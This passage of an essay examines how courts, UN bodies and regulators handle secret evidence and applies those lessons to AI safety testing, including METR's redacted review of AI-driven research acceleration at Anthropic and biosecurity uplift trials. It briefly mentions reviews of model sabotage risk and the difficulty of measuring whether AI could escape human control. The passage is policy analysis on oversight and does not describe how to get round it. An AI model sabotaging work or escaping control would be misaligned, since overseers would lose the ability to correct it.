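In its second judgment, in July 2013, the Court of Justice held that when a listed person disputes the summary, the EU has to show that the reasons are well founded, and the person does not have to prove them false. One sound reason can be enough to justify the listing. If the EU lacks evidence, it can ask the UN committee for it and, through the committee, the state that proposed the name. If no evidence arrives, the judges decide on what they have. They can read secret evidence that the person may not see.

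No evidence arrived. One allegation was that an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia might have been planned at a Bosnian bank in which Kadi held shares. The court thought this and most of the other allegations were specific enough for him to answer. But he had answered this one, and the EU had nothing to support it. Kadi won, and his case shows why a good gist is not sufficient. The summary he received met much the same standard of detail that the court had set for ZZ a few weeks earlier, but it did not prove the allegations.

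The Commission and several governments had argued that the EU could not produce information that another state would not hand over, and that a European court should not second-guess the Security Council. EU members faced a real risk of having to choose between obeying the court and obeying the UN Charter. They never quite had to, because the UN removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, nine months before the final judgment.

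Under the ruling, a state that keeps its evidence secret may lose the sanction. This is sensible for frozen assets, because a government can freeze them again if better evidence turns up. It would be riskier for a model that nobody can recall after release, though the invented board could impose a short ban while it repeated the test itself.

### The UN Ombudsperson

While Kadi was fighting his case, the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review listings. Since 2010, people on the list, which now also covers Islamic State, have been able to ask the Ombudsperson to recommend their removal. People on the UN's other sanctions lists cannot use this procedure.

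The Ombudsperson spends several months asking states for information, then presents the case to the petitioner, usually in person, and reports to the committee. If he recommends keeping the name, it stays. If he recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members want to keep it or a member refers the matter to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. One state alone therefore cannot block a removal within the committee. According to the United Nations, as of 2024 the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

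By September 2024, the committee had decided 102 cases through the full procedure and granted 71 of the requests, or about 70% (Malanjum, *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, 2024). It removed at least one more name in June 2025 (United Nations, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, 2025).

That is a far better rate than challengers usually achieve in court, but it doesn't mean that 70% of the listings were mistakes. Malanjum asks whether there is a good enough reason to list the person today, so someone who once helped al-Qaeda can succeed because he has stopped. People with strong cases may also be more likely to apply, though Malanjum thinks many listed people don't know that the office exists.

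The Ombudsperson has to make an agreement with each state whose secret evidence he wants to see. By September 2024 the office had 22 standing agreements or arrangements and one for a particular case. In 2017, when there were 19, the United Nations (2017) named the United States, Britain and France among the participants, but not Russia or China. An agreement can settle in advance how the Ombudsperson may use secret information in his report, so he and the state do not have to negotiate this against a deadline.

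An agreement does not oblige a state to share anything. In the two cases that finished during the six months Malanjum covered, seven states never replied to him. Some of the states that had proposed names sent detailed information, while others sent only their opinion. But he judges a case on the information he has gathered, so a listed person's explanation may be enough to get that person removed if no state answers it.

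Petitioners also learn more than they used to, because since June 2024 they have received the Ombudsperson's report, redacted for security, instead of a summary. Yassine Chekkouri received the report on his case two weeks after the committee removed him from the list. The whole process had taken more than fourteen months.

The office is less independent than its record suggests. Malanjum wrote that it still lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat, which administers it, and that earlier reforms had not solved the "underlying structural problems". He had no deputy to protect his staff if he left. The UN's cash shortage also threatened his trips to interview petitioners, and he considered these interviews critical for judging their credibility. States can also obstruct the interviews. The United Nations (2019) reported that one state declined to give the Ombudsperson a visa when he needed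 it, so he could not meet the petitioner in person.

### The documents about Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has its own laboratories and inspectors, so it depends less on what states tell it. It still had trouble with secret documents about Iran.

In 2005 the United States showed the agency material that appeared to come from an Iranian weapons programme. It described a project to process uranium, tests of high explosives, and work on fitting what looked like a nuclear warhead to a missile. The agency called these the "alleged studies" and asked Iran to explain them.

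Under a work plan that Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed in August 2007, Iran would give its assessment once it had received all the related documents. But the agency reported in May 2008 that it had much of the material only in electronic form and was "not authorized to provide copies to Iran". It had also seen some documents that it did not possess.

Iran replied that the documents were forgeries. It argued that electronic files are easy to fake and that these lacked the security markings real Iranian secrets would carry. It also said the agency had broken the work plan and that nobody should have to answer an accusation without seeing the evidence. The agency complained that Iran was criticising the documents' form and avoiding their substance. However, Iran had confirmed some details, such as its work on fast-acting detonators, which it said were for civilian and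 conventional military use.

Iran had an obvious motive to call genuine documents fake, and the supplier had a good reason to keep the originals from Iran. Iranian intelligence could use a complete copy to work out whose computer or desk it had come from, and the source might be killed. But in early 2003 the agency had received copies of letters that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Its experts soon found that the letters were fake, partly because one bore the signature of a minister who had left office more than a decade earlier, a mistake they could not have found in a summary.

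Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the agency, asked the states that had supplied the Iranian documents to let him share more. He reported that their restrictions made detailed discussions with Iran harder.

The agency could not get the documents released, so it tried to corroborate them. By November 2011 it had more than a thousand pages from the original supplier, information from more than ten other states, and the results of its own inquiries, including interviews with a member of a nuclear smuggling network. It compared the technical content, people, organisations and dates in these sources, found them consistent, and judged the information credible overall.

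Corroboration is a reasonable substitute for showing Iran everything, but it works only if the sources are independent. Allies share intelligence with each other, so reports from ten states may all come from one informant. Originator control makes this harder to detect, because each state can refuse to reveal where its report came from. The agency's own evidence does not have this weakness. When the agency later examined a building at the Parchin military site, satellite images and environmental samples did not support Iran's explanation of what the building was for.

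A diplomatic settlement ended the dispute. In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and on the same day it agreed a timetable with the agency for answering the remaining questions. In December the agency concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and some further work afterwards. It found that this work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some of the relevant skills, and it found no credible signs of such work after 2009. The agency's board closed the matter on 15 December.

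Iran still denied that it had ever had a weapons programme, and no neutral body had ruled publicly on whether the documents were genuine. Governments that mainly wanted to limit what Iran did next could accept this. A company would find it harder to accept, because it has no nuclear programme to offer in exchange for having an accusation dropped.

### A court that confirms nothing

In the Iranian dispute, everyone knew what the accusation was. The United States set up the Data Protection Review Court in 2022 for foreigners who suspect that American intelligence agencies have unlawfully collected their data, but the court does not even tell them whether there was anything to complain about.

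The United States created it to keep personal data flowing from Europe. The EU's Court of Justice had struck down an earlier arrangement in 2020, partly because the official who handled complaints could not bind the intelligence agencies and was not independent enough.

A European now complains to her national data protection authority, which forwards the complaint to an official in the American intelligence director's office. She can then apply to the court, where three judges review the official's decision with help from a special advocate. If the judges find a violation, they can order the agencies to correct it, for example by deleting her data.

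At the end she receives a standard reply that neither confirms nor denies that anyone spied on her. It states that the review either found no violation or led to an order requiring a remedy. Because the official's first reply uses similar wording, she has to decide whether to appeal without knowing whether she has already won.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Information security and classified national security information* (2022) bars the judges and special advocates from declassifying anything, or revealing information that would tend to show whether the complainant was under surveillance. The agencies therefore keep control of their secrets even when they lose a case. The American government must check at least every five years whether the information about her case has become public enough to share, but it has no duty to declassify it.

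Giving everyone the same answer makes sense because a foreign spy could otherwise file a complaint to find out whether the Americans were watching him. The uniform answer also makes it possible to accept complaints without requiring proof that anyone collected the complainant's data. A similar rule would let the biosecurity specialist ask for a review of the board's approvals.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision that allows the data transfers. He argued, among other things, that the review court was not independent, because the executive branch had created it and could change its rules. The General Court rejected his claim in September 2025, noting that the Attorney General could remove the review court's judges only for good cause. It assessed the situation as it stood in 2023, when the Commission approved the transfers, so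 it did not consider that President Trump had dismissed three members of the board that is supposed to check the review court's work in January 2025. Latombe appealed in October 2025.

The General Court could examine only the review court's design. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the judges are strict with the agencies, because the court sends the same letter whether or not it upholds a complaint.

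### Who tests a model first

If the developers agree, the British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced American models before release. Its results give British officials a second opinion independent of the American government.

*White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026), published in the London newspaper City AM on 25 September 2026, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The story came from Politico, which had published it the day before (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later refused to release the testing framework.

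An unnamed American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official gave a second reason, "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, but OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment and the White House did not reply. Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, without giving it to the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this but said the institute still had strong relationships with all the leading developers and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

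The request lasted less than three weeks after it became public. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions about the reversal either. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

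Lobbying was probably the only remedy available, because the institute had no legal right to the models and the White House had made a request that neither government published. But lobbying is unreliable. When Britain asked in June for an exemption from the export order on Anthropic's models, the answer was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*).

The Americans had a reasonable case for testing the model first. A model that can find unknown flaws in software may find them in American power stations, and each additional tester is another possible leak. A short head start would meet that concern, but a longer one would leave Britain relying on whatever the American agencies chose to pass on.

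That matters because a second state can repeat an AI test, which it can't do with most intelligence. The Americans could not question Curveball, and the IAEA could not inspect the computer that the Iranian documents came from. But if an American agency reports that a model gives serious help with a virus, the British institute can run its own test on the same model and control the result. It could then show the full transcript to a British judge, or give the developer a gist, without asking Washington. The September request would have prevented this for as long as it applied.

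Repeating a test would not always settle a disagreement. The American hacking benchmark is classified, so British testers might use easier questions and miss what the Americans found. If both countries took their questions from the same source, their testers might reach the same wrong answer. If the invented company's regulator relied entirely on an American result, a British judge might see only the conclusion, with no record of how the testers reached it.

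The Ombudsperson's agreements suggest a way to prepare for this. Before exchanging any results, the two governments could agree that a regulator may always tell a developer the test date, the model version and the general type of danger, and that a cleared reviewer in either country may read the complete record. If the supplying government still insisted on withholding the record in a particular case, the regulator could use the warning as a reason to run its own test, but not as its only evidence for a lasting ban.

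## What changes when the secret belongs to a company?

A company that withholds a test record is usually protecting its income, whereas an ally may be protecting a source who could be killed. The company can also decide to release the record without anyone else's permission.

Trade secrecy is a weaker ground for withholding hazard information. Under a 2016 EU directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Disclosure does not have to harm anyone except the owner. The law mainly protects the owner from rivals, and that is a poor reason to withhold information from a judge.

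In practice, a company's secret can be as hard to obtain as a government's. A court can order officials to produce a classified report because the government has it, but a regulator may have only what the company chose to send. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, which could not require it to.

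An outsider may have to get past both the regulator and the company. If the biosecurity specialist wants to show that the board approved a dangerous model, she needs the developer's own test results, which the board may have promised to keep confidential. American records law gives such promises considerable weight. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper sought figures on how much individual shops received through the food stamp programme. Courts had generally asked whether releasing business information would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that test. The government can now withhold information if a business keeps it private and provided it under an assurance of privacy.

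### Showing a secret to a rival's lawyers

Companies often sue their competitors, so courts are experienced in handling commercial secrets. In the United States, a judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may read a document and what they may do with it. The strictest category is often "attorneys' eyes only". For software, a typical order lets the other side's expert read the code on an offline computer in a locked room and print a limited number of pages.

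English courts use confidentiality rings, which are groups of named lawyers and experts who may see a rival's documents. Sometimes a ring includes one or two of the party's own employees. The members promise the court to use the documents only for the case, and a judge can punish a breach as contempt. In *Al Rawi*, Lord Dyson accepted these rings as an exceptional solution for commercial disputes, but he refused to allow closed trials without Parliament's approval.

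A lawyer in a confidentiality ring has much more freedom than a special advocate. She still works for the client, takes its instructions and can discuss everything with it except the protected material. She can also bring in an expert. If the invented company were disputing a private laboratory's test, its own outside biologist and engineer could read the full record, which would solve most of the problem that special advocates face.

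Nobody can forget what they have read, so American judges ask whether a lawyer helps the client make competitive decisions, such as setting prices or designing products, and bar those who do from seeing the secrets. This test is harder to apply to experts because the best ones often work in the industry. In *Infederation v Google* (2020), a price-comparison business accused Google of unfairly pushing it down the search results. Google relied on confidential documents about its algorithms but objected to the other side's expert seeing them because he advised websites on how to rank higher. The English judge told Google to either let the expert see the documents or stop relying on them.

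That ruling puts the disadvantage of secrecy on the party that benefits from it, as public interest immunity does with ministers. It works only when the owner of the secret is also trying to use it. A laboratory that had sold its test to the board and was not a party to the case would have much less to lose by refusing to disclose the secret.

A judge can also inspect documents alone. This is quick, and only one more person sees them. It suits a narrow question, such as whether a document contains a trade secret, but works poorly for a technical dispute because nobody present knows the other side's facts. Israel's detention cases had the same problem.

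### A phone contract for ten euros

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with an everyday version of the problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. Austria's data protection authority told Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment, but the company claimed trade secrecy.

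CK won in an Austrian court in 2019, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her no more information. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, thought the company had already told her enough. Yet the information she had showed that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract. A gist like that is worse than a vague one, because it misleads the affected person about where to look.

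In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. That kind of answer would also be useful to a developer like the invented company, which mostly wants to know what it would have to change about its model to get approval.

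The court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The court ruled this out because access must be decided case by case.

The Viennese judge had also asked what rights CK should have if only the authority or the court saw the secret. The Court of Justice set no minimum and left the question to the weighing of the competing interests. The 2016 directive does set a minimum for lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, where a judge who restricts access must still admit at least one person from each party, along with their lawyers.

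The invented company could not use the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, because that ruling concerns personal data and automated decisions about individuals. But the ruling's procedure would be easy to apply to the company's case, and a legislature could require it for any secret a regulator relies on.

### Two scores that nobody could check

American courts have split over what to do when an official relies on a private company's secret formula. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The report rated Loomis a high risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, would not reveal how the program weighed its factors.

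In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information behind the score, because it came from his criminal record and his answers to a questionnaire. It also found that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court told judges not to let a score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret and that some studies had raised doubts about its treatment of minority offenders.

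Such a warning is a weak remedy because the judge learns to be careful with the score but not whether it is too high or too low. Loomis could correct a wrong conviction date, but he could not argue that the program had given his age too much weight.

The Houston teachers did better. Their school district rated them partly with a program from the company SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The district wanted to dismiss most of the teachers who scored badly. It conceded that teachers could not verify their scores. It also admitted that it would not promptly correct an error, because recalculating one score could change everyone else's. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could and was still unable to reproduce the scores.

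In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. He thought SAS could keep its secrets, but that the district might then have to stop basing such important decisions on them. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

The cases differ mainly in how much depended on the score. The judge in *Loomis* could point to other grounds, whereas in Houston a low rating could end a teacher's career by itself, so a board that banned a model because of one private laboratory's secret score would be closer to the Houston case. But *Loomis* has more authority because it comes from a state's highest court, while the Houston decision is one trial judge's view in a case that settled.

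The Houston expert had access to code and still could not tell whether the scores were right, so a confidentiality ring needs to include the data and enough help to rerun the test.

### What AI developers may black out

California's SB 53 allows a redaction only where it is "necessary" to protect the interests the law lists or to comply with other laws. The developer must explain its redactions and keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to file that text with the state, so nobody routinely reads it. The copy is mainly useful if the attorney general, who alone can sue under these provisions, investigates. The largest developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the public cannot get these through a records request. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.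 A redaction that led readers to believe the opposite of the truth might break that rule, and a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have given the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to the originals on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

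The European Union distinguishes more clearly between what the public can see and what the regulator can see. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI can publish shortened versions of their safety documents, leaving out sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. But they promise to give the European Commission's AI Office the full versions. Only national security law can justify a redaction in the office's copy of the report on a particular model.

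The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information or refusing access. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential and ask only for what they need.

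Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to answer. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives everyone access to their own file, subject to legitimate confidentiality and business secrecy. That exception would matter if the evidence came from a rival. A developer whose model failed a competitor's proprietary test might get only the result and a summary of the method, and would have to ask for something like a confidentiality ring to see the rest.

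### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most revealing dispute so far about a developer's redactions fell outside all of these rules. It arose from a voluntary arrangement between Anthropic and METR, the non-profit evaluator that had also tested GPT-5. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build their successors, AI abilities could grow faster than outsiders can assess them.

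METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, with about fifteen interviews. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. They saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, figures for computing power and staffing, and forecasts for a future model. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

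METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the evaluators. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it.

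The evidence that outsiders can examine and dispute is mostly an index of benchmark scores. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods of calculation gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

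Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot argue about that evidence. According to METR, the company removed it because rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. The missing material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration.

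METR had kept the right to tell readers about the gap. It put a notice at the top of the report and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. It admitted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

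This last admission matters most to anyone deciding how far to rely on the report. Because the hidden evidence is ambiguous, readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, and a second team with the same access might have reached a different figure.

Bot Mutiny lists other disclosures that bear on trust. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

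METR's notices carry some weight because they vary. METR (2025) compared both versions of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance. After the GPT-5 evaluation, METR's Lucas Sato publicly listed the kinds of material it had redacted, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of this had affected the conclusions. Readers who know this history can see that the November notice describes a much larger gap.

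A company can also keep evidence out of a report without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. But the risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate. A duty to explain redactions, like California's, does not cover information the company never put in the document.

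### One sentence in two versions

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

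In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The missing doubt seems unlikely to have helped a competitor, since "about two, and possibly more" doesn't explain how to train a model faster. But the public would have learned that the company might be closer to its threshold than the report suggested. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was protecting its reputation. Anthropic may have thought "not yet" was a fair summary of an estimate it considered too high. METR could raise the question only because it had both versions.

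Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, sees a deeper problem with leaving such evidence to trusted reviewers in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about it that an auditor could confirm or reject. Accountants can check secret books because they broadly agree on how to do it. If evaluators have to invent the method as they go, other experts need to see the evidence so they can point out when the method is wrong.

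The counterargument is that METR would probably have seen much less if it had insisted on publishing everything. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He also thought Congress should subpoena the full version, which would let legislators read the evidence without giving it to rival developers.

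### The committee's request

The first request came from the UK House of Commons committee on business and science. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, gave Anthropic a week to hand over the unredacted METR report or justify each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. The only reason her letter gave for the redactions was that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off the company would continue to assess.

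Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but said Anthropic could still show it to his committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is right, because White's reason justifies keeping the report from OpenAI but not from a committee of MPs, who do not train AI models. Anthropic could reply that committees leak, that members and their staff may later work for a competitor, and that if it agrees once, every other parliament will ask. These worries are real, but Anthropic could reduce them by letting a few named people read a copy under supervision. METR (2026) describes similar precautions in its own office, where only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model and they refer to it by a codename.

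The committee may not be able to make a company hand over the information. The Commons can demand papers, but it has little power over documents a company keeps abroad. In 2018 another committee obtained internal Facebook documents, which a California court had sealed, only because a businessman who had copies happened to visit London.

### Safety, advantage or embarrassment

Anthropic's stated reason for redacting research methods is hard to classify as either safety or commercial interest. Withholding the methods keeps Anthropic ahead of its rivals, and if faster AI development is dangerous, it also makes the world safer. Asking about the company's true motive is therefore unlikely to settle the question.

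A reviewer can learn more by asking who could misuse the information. A working attack method is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so it makes sense to limit even how many cleared people read it. A training technique mainly helps people who train models, so a judge or regulator can safely read it. A sentence that would only embarrass the company helps neither attackers nor competitors. If a company gives the same reason for hiding all three, the reviewer should require it to justify each one separately.

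European courts already require something like this for medicines. When the drug company PTC Therapeutics tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report, the Court of Justice held in 2020 that the company had to explain specifically how releasing particular passages would damage it, and that a general claim of confidentiality was not enough.

Comparing the two versions also helps. Redactions made for safety should remove methods and leave the conclusions in, flattering or not. If the missing passages mostly contain doubts and bad results, as with the August report's estimate, the company should explain why it removed them. The reviewer can also check whether the company has published the same kind of figure when it was good.

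Details of a bottleneck that Anthropic faced in 2026 will probably be worth little to a competitor a few years later, so a company that cites commercial harm should be able to suggest a date for releasing such details. If it insists on indefinite secrecy, it is in effect claiming that the material is hazard information, and it should have to show what harm someone could do with it.

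## Can a hazard claim be tested without revealing the hazard?

Officials who withhold hazard information can often still describe the test that produced it. In another invented example, the board's classified test was a trial with 60 volunteers who had never worked in a laboratory. The testers asked them to complete a harmless stand-in for one step in making a dangerous virus. Of the 30 volunteers who could use the company's model and the internet, 18 finished the task, compared with 12 of the 30 who could use only the internet.

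The board tells the company that "success rose from 40% to 60%", but a few unusually capable volunteers in one group could account for much of the gap. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated trials. With 30 volunteers in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4/30 + 0.4 × 0.6/30), or about 0.126. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the 20-point difference gives a range from about minus 5 to plus 45 percentage points.

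The model might therefore hinder novices slightly or might more than double their success rate. If the board had tested 300 people in each group and found the same percentages, the range would be 12 to 28 percentage points, and the company would struggle to deny that the model helped.

The best single estimate is still a rise of 20 points, and the wide range doesn't show that the model is safe, so a cautious board might refuse. But the company could now use these numbers, which wouldn't help anyone make a virus, to argue for a larger trial, with a short ban while the board runs it.

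### The details behind a percentage

The company also needs to know the board's threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, gives an example in which a rise of at least 30 points in novices' success is one of five warning signs. In the example's invented trial, the best estimate is below 30 points, but the top of the range is above it. A company that doesn't know which of these two figures the board used can't tell whether it narrowly failed or whether the board was being cautious about a small trial.

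The comparison group matters just as much. Researchers sometimes limit its members to roughly the information that was online in 2023, to exclude other AI tools. That is a sensible way to measure what AI adds, but the board's ban removes only one model. If volunteers using a model already on sale would also succeed 60% of the time, the ban achieves much less than the gist implies.

The way a test is scored can hide a difference between two models or create one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test that OpenAI gave to its o3 model and the earlier o1. When the models had to pick one correct answer, both scored 59%. When the test's designers later required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

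A truthful gist can mislead by leaving out the main result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports how novices managed a sequence of laboratory tasks that ended in producing a virus. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was success in the core sequence, which only 4 of 77 people with AI achieved, against 5 of 76 with the internet alone. The estimated ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. But among people who stuck with the study, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of the others. A board could have reported only the cell-growth result without saying anything false.

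By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI clearly helped novices with biology tasks done at a computer, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The lower end of the interval was still a more than twofold improvement. The two results are compatible because answering questions about a virus is a different task from growing it. A gist worded only as "help with biology" leaves out that distinction.

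A useful technical gist would give the company most of the following:

| Content of the gist | What the company could check |
|---|---|
| Test date, exact model version and active safety controls | Whether the board tested the model the company plans to release |
| General type of task, and how the stand-in differs from the real danger | Whether success at the task says much about the danger |
| Number of participants, their training and how the board assigned them to groups | Whether the groups were comparable and large enough |
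| Tools and AI training that each group received | Whether the model caused the difference |
| Scoring rule, graders' qualifications and how often they agreed | Whether a different reasonable rule would change the result |
| Results for every outcome, with intervals | Whether the board picked the most alarming one |
| Threshold, and when the board set it | Whether the board moved the threshold after seeing the result |
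| Categories of withheld material, and who has checked them | What a cleared reviewer still needs to examine |

Some researchers think this emphasis on statistics is misplaced. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, including how they react to errors, and should not aim for a formal yes or no. Such descriptions could suggest better safeguards. But the invented board is using the study to make a single go-or-no-go decision, and the argument assumes that nobody is doing so.

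### Two standards for publishing tests

STREAM, the standard from McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A developer has to publish a sample question and answer for each benchmark, but may black out the pathogen and the method as long as readers can still see how hard the task is. If a detail is too dangerous to print, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it.

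*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, is more cautious. It divides information into three tiers. The public can learn who took part, which models the evaluators tested, the main findings and the study's limitations, including its statistical power. Trusted experts can also see detailed methods and full descriptions of the feared attack. Only those responsible for dealing with a specific weakness in a model learn how to exploit it.

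The two schemes differ most on how much to publish about methods. STREAM asks developers to publish a detailed account of how testers drew out a model's best performance. The forum would generally share that only among trusted experts, though it notes that many experts wanted it public. The forum would also keep detailed methods for trials with human volunteers out of public reports. STREAM's 28 criteria do not cover such trials, but McCaslin and colleagues add preliminary advice to disclose as much about the task as safety allows.

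The forum also suggests that once a model crosses a danger threshold, a developer might publish little more than the overall risk level. This is reasonable for a public report, since the developer has the full results. If a regulator followed the same rule when writing to a developer, the developer would get the least detail when it most needed to respond.

Developers have met only part of the more demanding standard. Three reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were among the most detailed then available. Reed and colleagues checked them against STREAM. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report included a sample question or specified what result would have changed its conclusion.

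Outside evaluators can also publish a useful summary without the dangerous content. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reported testing pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 with the biological content filter switched off. The model beat every human expert's score on the question-based tests, but the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive.

STREAM rates only the reporting. A developer could get full marks for an honest account of a badly designed test, although readers would then have the information they need to criticise the design.

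### Publishing a fingerprint first

The company may worry that the board will alter its records before a judge reads them. A cryptographic commitment can rule this out. It relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string.

The board would use it like this:

1. Before the trial, the board writes down its sample size, scoring rule and threshold. It adds a long random number to the file, computes the fingerprint and publishes it.
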